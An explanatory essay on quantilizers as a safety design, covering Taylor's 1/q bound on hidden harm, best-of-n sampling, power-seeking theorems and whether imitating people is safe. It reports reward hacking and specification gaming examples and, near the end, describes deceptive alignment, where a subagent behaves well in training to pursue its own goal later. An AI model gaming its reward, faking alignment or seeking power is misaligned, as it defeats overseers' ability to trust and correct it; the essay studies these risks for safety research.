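# Quantilizers and human imitation: can a limited optimiser inherit its safety from people?

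## What a quantilizer is and what problem it addresses

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that pursues a goal without pursuing it as hard as it can. Theorists usually model a rational agent as a maximiser, which scores every available action and takes the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers have some reason to trust, usually a prediction of what people would do in the same situation. It ranks those actions by score, keeps a top share, such as the best tenth, and picks one from that share at random.

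Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index page for forum posts on the subject, dates Taylor's first post to 28 September 2015. MIRI's *New paper* announced *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* that November, and the paper appeared in 2016 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls it the first formal proposal for dealing with agents that game their instructions. Carey also notes that a group working on robot planning independently developed the same method in 2017, without analysing in much detail why it worked. GreaterWrong still describes quantilization as more a tool for thinking than a design that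 someone could build.

### Why maximising a proxy score goes wrong

Taylor's opening example is an agent with the task of making money on the stock market. Its designers tell it to maximise expected profit, which leaves out nearly everything else they care about. A market crash would wipe out other people's savings, but the agent's profit doesn't include that loss, and the agent may profit greatly from a crash if it has bet on falling prices. It ranks its plans by expected profit and carries out the top one, even if that plan sets off a panic. Profit here is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and the lost savings are a hidden cost, a harm that the proxy score doesn't count.

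In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem, now called Goodhart's law, in which a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of gaps in the theory of agents, describes at least four ways this can happen. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get a team that plays less well than its height suggested, because height is only loosely correlated with skill. Someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain has mistaken a correlation for a cause. Other agents may manipulate the measure on purpose. Quantilizers most directly address the fourth way, which the survey calls extremal Goodhart. Here the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range of actions, but strong optimisation selects actions outside that range, where it no longer does. This case is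 worrying because a designer who tests the agent under weak optimisation may see no fault in the proxy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A text generator has three possible outputs, which it produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward meant to measure acceptability also includes a spurious feature, on which the rare third output scores highest, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the generator's usual output, the reward is a decent guide, since it ranks the two common outputs correctly and correlates positively with acceptability. But a maximiser always picks the third output, whose acceptability is 0.4, while a random draw from the generator averages 0.74.

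Training runs on real models also show the score separating from the goal. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning models, the proxy reward favoured certain surface features of the answers. It climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over some 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed near zero. The optimisation brought no improvement but did little harm. Carey lists older examples from games and simulations, including a boat-racing agent that circled a single bonus indefinitely instead of finishing the race, and simulated walkers that evolved very long legs and then fell over, which briefly gave them a high velocity. For large language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives an account close to extremal Goodhart: heavy optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial marks of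 quality dominate the score.

### Settling for good enough

One old answer is satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon coined in the 1950s for taking an option that clears some threshold instead of looking for the best one. For example, a trading agent that only has to reach an expected profit of $10,000 can do so without crashing the market.

Unfortunately, a satisficer has no reason to avoid crashing the market either. The most extreme plan passes its threshold along with the modest ones. The threshold doesn't determine which passing plan the agent takes, so the choice may depend on the order in which it considers them or how easy each one is to carry out. Building a maximiser and giving it the goal would pass in almost any situation, because a competent maximiser should reach the target if it is within reach at all. For an agent that can write software, this may also be a much shorter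 plan than doing the work itself. MIRI calls the possibility of such a plan the obvious objection to satisficing.

Taylor's proposal supplies the missing rule for choosing among the good-enough plans. The agent draws one at random, weighting each plan by how common it is in the trusted distribution. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice, but how often a quantilizer does it is limited by how common it is in that distribution. If people in the agent's position would build one one time in a million, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% will do so at most one time in ten thousand. MIRI slightly overstates the point in writing that a quantilizer which deems such delegation bizarre "will avoid" it. Delegation is still possible, and it is rare only if it is already rare among people. In a firm whose engineers train optimisers for a living, it is common.

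### The definition, with ten actions

Write γ(a) for the probability that the base distribution, the trusted one, gives to an action a. Write U(a) for the action's proxy score, and q for the selection fraction, a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Rank the actions by U, and for each action let M(a) be the combined probability, under γ, of all the actions that rank above it. The quantilizer takes action a with probability

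Q(a) = min( γ(a), max(0, q − M(a)) ) / q

If an action and everything ranked above it fit inside the top q, the action's probability is multiplied by 1/q. If the actions above it already fill the top q, it gets zero probability. At most one action can straddle the threshold, and it gets the remaining probability. Carey gives an equivalent definition and lets the designer order actions with equal scores in any way.

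The "top q" is a share of probability, not of the number of actions. If an agent has a thousand possible actions and q = 0.1, it goes down the ranking from the best action until the actions it has kept have a total probability of 0.1 under the base distribution. This may take three actions or nine hundred.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a trading agent has ten plans for the coming month. For each plan, γ is the share of human traders who would follow it, and U is its expected profit in thousands of dollars.

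| Plan | γ | U | Q at q = 0.25 | Q at q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Bet on a fall, then start a panic with fake orders | 0.01 | 90 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| B. Borrow heavily to back one well-researched firm | 0.04 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| C. Buy into a neglected small firm | 0.05 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| D. Trade on a merger already announced | 0.08 | 25 | 0.32 | 0 |
| E. Buy a basket of fast-growing firms | 0.12 | 20 | 0.28 | 0 |
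| F. Buy an index fund | 0.20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| G. Buy large, steady firms | 0.18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| H. Buy government bonds | 0.15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| I. Hold cash | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J. Follow a stranger's tip | 0.07 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.25, the quantilizer considers plans from the top of the table down until their probabilities, in the second column, add up to 0.25. Plans A to D total 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.18, so all four fit. Plan E has probability 0.12, but only 0.07 of that fits within the threshold. The quantilizer therefore picks E with probability 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28, whereas it would pick a plan of the same size that fit entirely with probability 0.48. It never picks plan F, although F is the most common plan among traders. At q = 0.10, the threshold falls exactly between C and D, so no plan is split.

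Expected profit rises as q falls. Traders as a group average $10,900, the quantilizer with q = 0.25 averages $29,600, and the one with q = 0.10 averages $40,000.

At q = 1 every plan is included, so Q equals γ and the quantilizer imitates the human mixture without regard to profit. As q shrinks towards 0, the less profitable plans drop out one after another, and at q = 0.01 and below only plan A remains. The quantilizer is then a maximiser, but only among plans that have some probability under γ. An eleventh plan that would earn ten times as much as A, but that no trader would ever follow, has zero probability under γ. The quantilizer would therefore never choose it at any value of q, though an ordinary maximiser would.

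At intermediate values of q, a quantilizer can do better than either imitation or maximisation. In the earlier example of a generator with three outputs, setting q = 0.5 leaves two outputs in the top half. The rare, bad, high-scoring output takes up 0.02 of the probability and the best output takes up the other 0.48, so the quantilizer produces them 4% and 96% of the time. Average acceptability is 0.88, against 0.74 for imitation and 0.4 for maximisation. The design is meant for cases like this, where the score is right about the common options and wrong about a rare one, because the random draw seldom lands on the rare one. If q is lowered to 0.02, the quantilizer picks the bad output every time.

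### Why the trusted distribution is usually a human one

The definition of a quantilizer doesn't require any reference to people. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2017) analyse a quantilizing agent without a human model. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state of its environment, chooses uniformly among the states whose observed reward reaches a set level, then goes to the chosen state and stays there. If states with a falsely high reward make up a small enough fraction of the environment, the agent will probably choose one whose observed reward is accurate. Nobody can count the harmful plans in the same way in the stock market, or anywhere else with an enormous range of possible plans. Most random sequences of trades are noise, and there is no particular reason to expect that harmless plans outnumber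 harmful ones among the few that make a great deal of money.

A more informative starting point is to weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it, as MIRI suggests. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Favouring high scores steers the agent towards results that a digital copy of a person might not reach, while the human weighting, γ, keeps it near strategies that people would recognise. For instance, an agent with the goal of lowering cancer rates could succeed by spreading some other fatal disease. That plan might score well, but hardly anyone who set out to fight cancer would adopt it, so γ gives it almost no weight.

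This assumes that people's actions reveal some of what they care about but fail to write down. In *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 forum post, Carey argues that a teacher may forget to list some possible failures in the stated goal, but ought not to leave out the mistakes that the teacher often makes. For example, a trader may never think to write "do not crash the market", yet goes to work each day without crashing it. On this view, demonstrations provide some of the instructions missing from the stated goal. A machine can also learn from them. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, an early post on how to train approximate quantilizers, relays the suggestion that the base distribution be an estimate of what a human would do.

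Demski and Garrabrant liken a trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be sound, even though nobody has inspected any single apple. They then ask where such distributions would come from, and the usual answer is people. But a quantilizer ranks the apples by a rough measure of quality and picks from the top fraction q, rather than from the whole heap. In the trading example, one trader in a hundred would start a panic, and that plan ranks first because a crash is profitable. The quantilizer follows it four times in a hundred at q = 0.25 and ten times in a hundred at q = 0.10. Taylor proved that expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level, which is reassuring to the extent that the human level is low.

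For most purposes it does seem to be low. People trade, drive, write software and run hospitals with mostly tolerable results. But those results come from human behaviour as a whole, and a quantilizer draws only on the highest-scoring part of it, where people who cheat may be far more common. The case for the design therefore depends on whether selecting from human behaviour in this way preserves whatever makes it tolerable.

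## The guarantee: harm at most 1/q times the human level

A quantilizer that selects from human behaviour takes some actions more often than people do, but never more than 1/q times as often. If people seldom do serious harm, this cap keeps the quantilizer's expected harm low too, including harm from actions the designers never thought to forbid.

### The proof

Let c(a) be the hidden harm done by action a, which is zero for a safe action and large for one that crashes a market. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so nobody has to know what c is.

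The first step is the cap itself. The formula for Q(a) takes the smaller of two numbers, one of which is γ(a), and divides it by q, so

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Next, multiply both sides by the hidden cost. Because c(a) is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction:

Q(a) c(a) ≤ γ(a) c(a) / q

Finally, add up both sides over all the actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side becomes the human one divided by q:

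E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q

The expected harm is at most 10 times that of following the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. MIRI gives both figures in its announcement of Taylor's paper.

How close a quantilizer comes to this limit depends on where the harmful plan ranks. Suppose that in the trading example plan A, the panic, costs other people $1 million and the other nine plans cost them nothing. The average hidden cost is then $10,000 among traders, $40,000 for the quantilizer with q = 0.25 and $100,000 for the one with q = 0.10, so both quantilizers reach the limit exactly. If the harmful plan were instead E, which straddles the threshold at q = 0.25, the average would be $120,000 among traders and $280,000 for that quantilizer, an increase by a factor of 2.3, compared with a limit of 4. If it were J, the stranger's tip, the quantilizer would do no harm, because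 it never picks J.

The same inequality also bounds the probability of a catastrophe. If c(a) is 1 for actions that lead to a catastrophe and 0 for all others, the expected cost equals the probability of a catastrophe, so a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to cause one as a human is.

The proof uses the proxy score U only to rank actions, and it works for any ranking. The bound would hold even if the score were pure noise or written by an enemy of the designers. It also holds for every hidden cost at once, so the designers don't need a list of dangers. But the bound is only a multiple of the harm humans would cause, and the designers can't learn from the proof how large that harm is.

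### Why no other rule scores higher at the same risk

Taylor's optimality theorem shows that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any selection rule with the same worst-case multiple of human-level harm.

The argument has two parts. The first shows that any rule with the guarantee must obey the cap. If a rule took some action more than 1/q times as often as people do, and the hidden cost were zero except on that action, the rule's expected cost would be more than 1/q times the human cost, breaking the guarantee. Nobody knows which actions carry the hidden cost, so the rule must obey the cap on every action.

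For the second part, a rule must divide a total probability of 1 among the actions, giving each action a at most γ(a)/q. It scores highest by giving the best action its full γ(a)/q, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what the quantilizer does.

With a cap of 4, therefore, no rule in the trading example can have a higher expected profit than the $29,600 that the quantilizer earns at q = 0.25. Another rule might usually imitate a random trader but sometimes deliberately take the top-scoring plan. To keep the chance of a panic at 4%, it can do this only about 3% of the time, and its expected profit is $13,300. Both rules expose the public to the same worst case, but the second uses all of its permitted extra risk on a single plan.

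The theorem assumes a designer who knows only the hidden cost's sign and its human average. A designer who also knows that fake orders ruin other people should delete plan A, and will then do better than the theorem's optimum. In the theorem, "best" means the highest proxy score for a given exposure to unknown harm.

The best choice of q depends heavily on how much unseen harm people already do. If their average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q, and lowering q raises both the expected score and k/q. In the trading example, if k is $2,000, this guaranteed figure is highest at q = 0.18, where it is $22,200. If k is $8,000, it is highest at q = 0.68, where it is only $4,900, not much above the $2,900 that pure imitation guarantees. Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate k, and the theorem doesn't help because k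 is one of its inputs.

### Best-of-n sampling obeys the same limit

Developers of language models already use a close relative of the quantilizer, called best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The base distribution is the first model's ordinary output.

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n draws. If the model gives an answer with probability π(y), the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is at most n times π(y). Best-of-n therefore returns any answer at most n times as often as the model would give it in a single draw, and the rest of the proof holds with n in place of 1/q.

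*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n returns an answer y, assuming that no two answers have the same score. It is F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y and G(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The cap of n times π(y) also follows from this formula, because F(y) − G(y) = π(y) and the difference of the nth powers factors into π(y) times a sum of n terms, each at most 1.

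In the trading example, drawing four traders at random and copying the one with the most profitable plan gives a 3.9% chance of the panic, against 4% for the quantilizer with q = 0.25. The expected profit is about $25,500, some $4,000 less than the quantilizer's. The optimality theorem predicts a shortfall, which arises here because in about 18% of cases the best of the four plans is only the index fund, which the quantilizer never picks. This best-of-n method is more convenient, however, because it needs no estimate of where the top quarter begins.

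Work on language models usually measures departure from the base model by KL divergence instead, which is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more common each answer has become. Beirami and colleagues show that for best-of-n this is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that many earlier papers had given as the exact value. If a model has only two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

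To guard against rare disasters, though, we need to limit the largest ratio rather than the average. A dangerous answer that was rare enough to begin with could become a thousand times more common without moving the average much. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the analysis to Rényi divergences, a family of measures with a parameter, α, that puts more weight on the largest ratios as it rises. Its upper bound for best-of-n approaches log n as α goes to infinity, which corresponds to a largest ratio of n and agrees with the simple counting argument.

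The cap doesn't stop harm from growing with n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-n as open to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers. Its remedy is to mark down atypical answers before ranking them, which changes the score but not the cap. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), a paper on a private version of the method, cites a result that regret, the shortfall in true reward, can grow roughly as the square root of n when the reward model is inaccurate. The cap implies a ceiling of the same order, because if the score's root-mean-square error over the base distribution is ε, its average error over the selected answers is at most √n times ε. The proxy score still improves as n grows, since the selected answer scores at least as well as a fresh draw in n/(n + 1) of comparisons.

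### When actions have hidden benefits as well

The guarantee assumes that hidden costs are never negative, but actions can also have hidden benefits. A trader who buys into a neglected small firm may keep it in business, and the trader's profit doesn't include the jobs saved. If c(a) is negative for some actions, the second step of the proof fails, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

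Carey analyses this case in a setting called the robust reward problem. An agent knows the explicit reward U and the distribution of human demonstrations, γ, but not the hidden reward I. True performance is U(a) + I(a), so a negative value of I is a hidden cost. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the human average of I is at least −k, which means that people lose no more than k on average through whatever the designers left out of U. The agent looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance, which is its performance under the worst hidden reward that fits these conditions. The best strategy depends on how high and how low the hidden reward can be.

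| Limits on the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above b | Quantilizing, for a suitable q | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)b/q |
| Never below −L | Maximising or imitating, whichever is higher | max U − L, or E_γ[U] − k |
| No limit either way | Imitating | E_γ[U] − k |

Taylor's original case is the first row with b = 0. The general formula follows from the same bound. If I never exceeds b, then b − I(a) is never negative, so it can be treated as the hidden cost. Its human average is at most k + b, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (k + b)/q. Subtracting b gives the limit on the quantilizer's expected loss from hidden effects. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, that limit is 10 if b = 0 and 55 if b = 5. Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset harm in the human average. That average may be close to zero because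 many people do unnoticed good while a few do great damage, and a quantilizer may drop the beneficial actions and keep the damaging ones.

In the second row, losses have a floor, as they might if a supervisor could undo any action at a fixed cost L. Imagine an opponent who chooses the hidden reward after seeing the agent's strategy. Against a quantilizer, the opponent can put the full loss on every action that the quantilizer keeps, and place the compensating benefits on the actions it drops. The human average still looks fine. The quantilizer loses L whatever it does, so it might as well have taken the highest-scoring action. Imitation escapes this trap because it drops nothing. (Carey's theorem as printed places every strategy below both the maximiser's figure and the imitator's, but the proof supports only the higher of the two.)

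If hidden costs and benefits can be arbitrarily large, any departure from imitation can be ruinous. In the trading example, the quantilizer with q = 0.25 follows plan B, borrowing heavily, four times as often as traders do, and never buys the index fund, plan F. Suppose B has a hidden cost of $25 and F a hidden benefit of $5. Since 4% of traders follow B and 20% follow F, the human average is zero. The quantilizer follows B 16% of the time, so it loses $4 on average. If both hidden effects are a billion times larger, the human average is still zero, but the quantilizer loses $4 billion on average. The same construction works against any strategy that takes even one action more often than people do.

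The task determines which row applies. The assumption of one-sided costs seems to fit a narrow job, where the score covers most of the good the agent can do but leaves out ways it can do damage. It fits poorly when an agent acts in the wider world, where its smallest acts may have enormous consequences, good or bad. MIRI reports that Taylor had already identified this problem, which is that ordinary quantilizers behave badly when everyday actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey concludes that the theory gives useful guarantees only when hidden reward has an upper limit. Only one of the three simulated tasks in Carey's experiments meets that condition.

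### Why an imitation bonus is no substitute

A simpler design might seem to do the same job. The agent takes the single action that scores highest on a combination of profit and resemblance to people, such as U(a) + λ log γ(a). This score penalises unusual actions, and the designer sets the strength of the penalty by adjusting λ.

In the trading example, with U in thousands of dollars, an agent with λ = 26 always starts a panic, while one with λ = 27 always buys the index fund. No value of λ makes the panic rare but possible, because the agent takes the best action with probability 1. That makes the chosen action 1/γ(a) times as likely as it is under γ, which is 100 times for the panic and 5 times even for the index fund, the most popular plan.

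The multiple has no upper limit when there are many possible actions. A real trading plan specifies amounts, times and prices, and hardly any two people would choose exactly the same one, so each exact plan has a tiny probability under γ. Carey points out that in a continuous range of actions every single action has probability zero, so any rule that settles on one has unlimited worst-case loss, even if the action looks ordinary. An ordinary-looking action will usually be harmless, but the combined score leads the agent to the plan whose profit is most exaggerated for how unusual it is, and the guarantee is missing where the score is most likely to be wrong. Carey found that the published methods for combining imitation with reinforcement learning were all variations on such a weighted sum, and none was designed to handle errors in the reward.

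Randomising helps, but how the agent randomises matters. A common training objective for language models rewards a high average score and penalises KL divergence from the base model. As Beirami and colleagues note, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β set at $10,000, an agent that applies this rule to the ten trading plans starts a panic 93% of the time, because the panic's extra profit easily outweighs the penalty. If rewards are bounded, the multiple is too, but its limit grows exponentially with the spread of the rewards, whereas a quantilizer multiplies each probability by no more than 1/q however large the rewards become.

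### The base distribution carries the safety

The proof of the bound doesn't require γ to have anything to do with people. The bound would still hold if γ were a distribution over random motor commands, or over all computer programs below a certain length, but it would be much less reassuring.

One objection to quantilizers supposes that γ is spread over all possible strategies, each written as a string of bits. The best strategy that takes n bits to specify then has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ will do at least as well as a maximiser that has to choose among n-bit strategies. A maximiser with slightly more than n bits can also match the quantilizer. If a fixed formula generates a long list of random strategies, one from the top 1/2ⁿ will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries, and the maximiser can specify it by its position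 in the list, which takes only about n bits to write down.

Quantilizing over all strategies therefore achieves the same score as maximising with an output limited to log₂(1/q) bits, up to a fixed number of extra bits. According to the objection, this means quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of confining a powerful maximiser by restricting its output, an approach few people in the field consider sufficient.

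For a broad, indiscriminate base distribution, this seems right. If a robot's job is to make coffee, nearly every random sequence of motor commands leaves it twitching on the floor, so q would have to be extremely small for the quantilizer to have a realistic chance of making any. If one sequence in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds, the quantilizer is comparable to a maximiser with a thousand bits of optimisation, which is enough for a fairly elaborate scheme.

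The reply is that a quantilizer's safety and capability are limited by its base distribution, γ. Suppose people steer a robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best quarter of their attempts will make coffee reliably. Here q is 1/4, so log₂(1/q) is 2 bits. The equivalence still holds in a sense, since the system resembles a maximiser that can send two bits to a human operator, who then does what a human operator might do anyway. But two bits leave the maximiser very little room to scheme. The actions in γ are mostly sensible already, and the selection rule only chooses among them.

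Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show the same dependence by counting goals. They take a moment in the video game Pac-Man when the player can either run into a ghost and die or escape and later reach a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them, and survival is the better choice in the other four. A maximiser with an arbitrary goal therefore tends to stay alive, because survival leads to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli call this tendency to keep options open power-seeking.

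This tendency comes from the decision being retargetable, not from maximising. A decision is retargetable if swapping the values of two outcomes also swaps the agent's choice. Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, meaning that such swaps can turn the smaller set into n different parts of the larger one. Then, for any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for agents that maximise, agents that minimise, satisficers, agents that draw a few outcomes at random and take the best, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. If gaining power opens up 500 times as many outcomes, choosing at random from the top tenth of them doesn't remove the tendency to seek power.

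The theorem for uniform quantilizers requires a uniform base distribution γ, so it doesn't carry over to a γ that comes from people. Under a uniform γ, swapping the values of two outcomes swaps their chances of selection. In the human case the two outcomes also have different base probabilities, which the swap doesn't change. A quantilizer will therefore attempt a grab for power that people almost never attempt at most 1/q times as often as they do, whatever values anyone assigns to the outcomes.

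The theorem counts possible goals, and designers don't pick goals by shuffling outcomes, so it isn't a forecast. Turner and Tadepalli write that they haven't proved that anyone will build power-seeking agents, and Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems can reveal about whether AI soon threatens humanity's survival. The argument about quantilizers relies only on the narrower point that a mild selection rule on its own gives no protection.

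A low average rate of harm is also not enough to make a base distribution good. If 999 actions in 1,000 do nothing and the other is effective but dangerous, the average harm is tiny. But anyone who wants results will lower q, or keep rerunning the agent, until it takes the dangerous action. The designers need a distribution in which useful actions are fairly common and most of them are harmless, and human behaviour is the obvious candidate.

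### The inheritance argument

The case for a quantilizer built on human behaviour can now be set out as an argument with five premises.

1. **People rarely cause catastrophe.** When people face the agent's task, their expected hidden cost is low enough to remain tolerable after multiplication by 1/q.
2. **The model of people is accurate.** In practice γ is a prediction of what people would do, and the cap applies to the prediction. If the model makes a harmful action r times as common as it is among people, the limit for that action rises to r/q times the human rate.
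3. **Hidden costs are one-sided.** The things left out of the score are harms, or at least any hidden benefits are small. Otherwise the agent may lose the benefits that were offsetting people's harms.
4. **The agent chooses once.** The bound covers a single draw from γ, which may be a draw of a whole plan. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the agent selects afresh each time.
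5. **A mild q is enough to be useful.** The top tenth or hundredth of what people do has to be good enough for the job, since a far smaller q would make the guarantee worthless.

If all five hold, the agent does better work than a typical person, and its expected harm is at most a modest multiple of the human level, which is low.

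## What could be inherited from people: good values or only ordinary harmlessness

The first premise of the inheritance argument, that people rarely cause catastrophe, is hard to dispute as a description of everyday life. But people can be harmless for different reasons, some of which may not apply to a machine.

Three traders might never have started a market panic, each for a different reason. One has good values and would hate to see strangers lose their savings. Another cares little about strangers but has restraint, and avoids placing fake orders that could start a panic, partly out of habit and partly for fear of prison. The third would gladly start one but is too weak to, having only $20,000 to trade. An imitator trained on their records learns the same thing from all three, that traders don't start panics.

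The 1/q limit holds whatever the reason for people's good behaviour, but it is relative to people in the agent's own situation. Suppose that 10 traders in 1,000 would start a panic if they could, but only one of those 10 has enough money. The records show a rate of 0.1%, so designers who choose q = 0.1 expect the agent's rate to be at most 1%. If they then give the agent a billion dollars, the right comparison is with traders who have a billion dollars. Those traders would start a panic 1% of the time, so the limit for the agent is 10%. The designers' estimate was too low because they assumed the other nine traders were unwilling to start a panic, when they only lacked the money.

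In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith offers a way to separate restraint from values. Whether an AI tries to seize power depends on how content it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, how much it fears a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power. Carlsmith argues that safety can rest mainly on aversion to the methods, even if the AI doesn't share our long-term goals. People already live together on something like these terms. Their values differ, and most would resist being killed or brainwashed, but they aren't trying to wipe each other out.

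This is encouraging for quantilizers, because they could be safe without inheriting anything as elusive as human values. But fear of failure restrains people only while failure is likely. A trader who obeys the law for fear of prison has less reason to obey it once nobody can enforce it, so some of what looks like restraint is only a lack of power. Carlsmith also warns that an AI with long-term goals may look for a plan that its scruples don't rule out.

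### Is a quantilizer like a clone?

The learning theorist Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a safety standard that doesn't require an AI to share anyone's values. Under this "Hippocratic principle", an AI shouldn't make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than they would be if the user carried on alone. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2021) describes a design that Kosoy intends to meet this standard. The AI and the user share a keyboard, and the user regularly reports how likely success and failure seem over the coming hours and months. The AI learns to predict what the user will do and how hopeful the user will be afterwards. It then samples five courses of action from its prediction of the user's next hour and follows the one it predicts will leave the user most hopeful.

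This is best-of-n sampling with n = 5, so if the user runs at most a 1% risk of irreversible disaster in that hour, the AI runs at most a 5% risk. Byrnes gives the example of a user who occasionally plays Russian roulette. A maximiser that mistook the game for a good idea might play it every time, whereas this AI would play at most five times as often as the user. The AI takes over from the user only if it can show that the benefits outweigh the added risk. This calculation depends on the user judging the risk of disaster accurately, and a user who takes such risks may misjudge it.

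In the discussion under the post, Byrnes considered whether to call such an AI "aligned", the field's word for an AI that is on our side. Byrnes distinguished "good alignment", where the AI helps a person work faster and better without doing anything more dangerous than the person would have done alone, from "even better alignment", where it pursues what the person would want after careful reflection. To defend the first sense, Byrnes imagined copying a person's brain to create an exact clone. By common sense, the clone seems aligned with the original, and Byrnes put an agent that quantilizes from human behaviour in roughly the same category. Byrnes was making a point about terminology, and did not personally believe in the quantilization picture. Another participant wanted to reserve "aligned" for AIs with the right values.

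One commenter accepted the comparison for mild selection, when a quantilizer amounts to a slightly "lucky" imitation of a person. But under hard selection, especially if repeated at every step, the commenter expected an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviour because doing so serves its own purposes. Byrnes had already wondered whether confidence in the system's alignment should fall as selection gets harder.

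The commenter seems right about where the comparison fails. A clone has the original's values as well as its habits, so if it notices that a plan would ruin someone, it can react as the original would. A quantilizer takes only the probability of each action from people, then changes those probabilities according to a score. If it chooses a plan each day at q = 0.001, it does every day what a person would do on the highest-scoring day in a thousand. A person might choose any one of those plans, but a whole life of them may be unlike any human life.

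A clone would also start with the same money and working speed as the original. Byrnes acknowledges that a quantilizer might make only modestly better choices than people but work far faster, which would remove one of the ordinary limits on what a person can do.

### Why a good imitator shouldn't take over the world

With q = 1, a quantilizer only imitates people, so its safety depends on whether imitation is safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a sufficiently advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from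 people, they want anyone who predicts such an outcome to justify every step of the argument for it.

They then rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Most of these involve a "subagent", a part of the imitator that takes over its behaviour for its own purposes. Two of the rebuttals bear most directly on whether imitation can fail because of something within the imitator.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has argued that anything able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the argument, the planner inside the imitator then finds that controlling humanity is the best way to achieve its ends. They answer that people plan fairly well but rather lazily, and that an imitator has to reproduce only this, not planning that would use every resource in reach.

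They also point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the routine works out which keystrokes would send the emails and bank transfers needed to manufacture some computers. Its output is a list of keystrokes in the machine's memory, and no computers get built unless something else presses the keys. The routine would be dangerous if its task were to choose which values to write to that memory for their effect on the outside world, but simulating a person who plans doesn't involve that task.

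This is a good reply to the idea that an ability to plan must turn into a desire to rule. It is less reassuring about a quantilizer, which has all three of the missing inputs. Its designers supply a goal, the proxy score; the base distribution supplies the actions; and the agent needs some model of the actions' effects to rank them. It then carries out the action it selects. Even if the imitator inside a quantilizer is harmless, the selection process around it is a planner with a goal, restrained mainly by the 1/q limit.

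The other argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which used examples from reinforcement learning (training by reward) rather than imitation. An imitator learns by predicting what a person did. After each prediction, training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the person's actual choice more probable. If a subagent with its own goal arose inside the network, it might imitate people perfectly during training so that these adjustments wouldn't change it, then pursue its goal once people started using the system.

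Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a subagent would have the beliefs it needs. It would have to believe that it is part of a computer on Earth and that its world will continue after the next adjustment. Predicting people accurately requires knowledge of the outside world, but not the belief that one's own calculations affect it.

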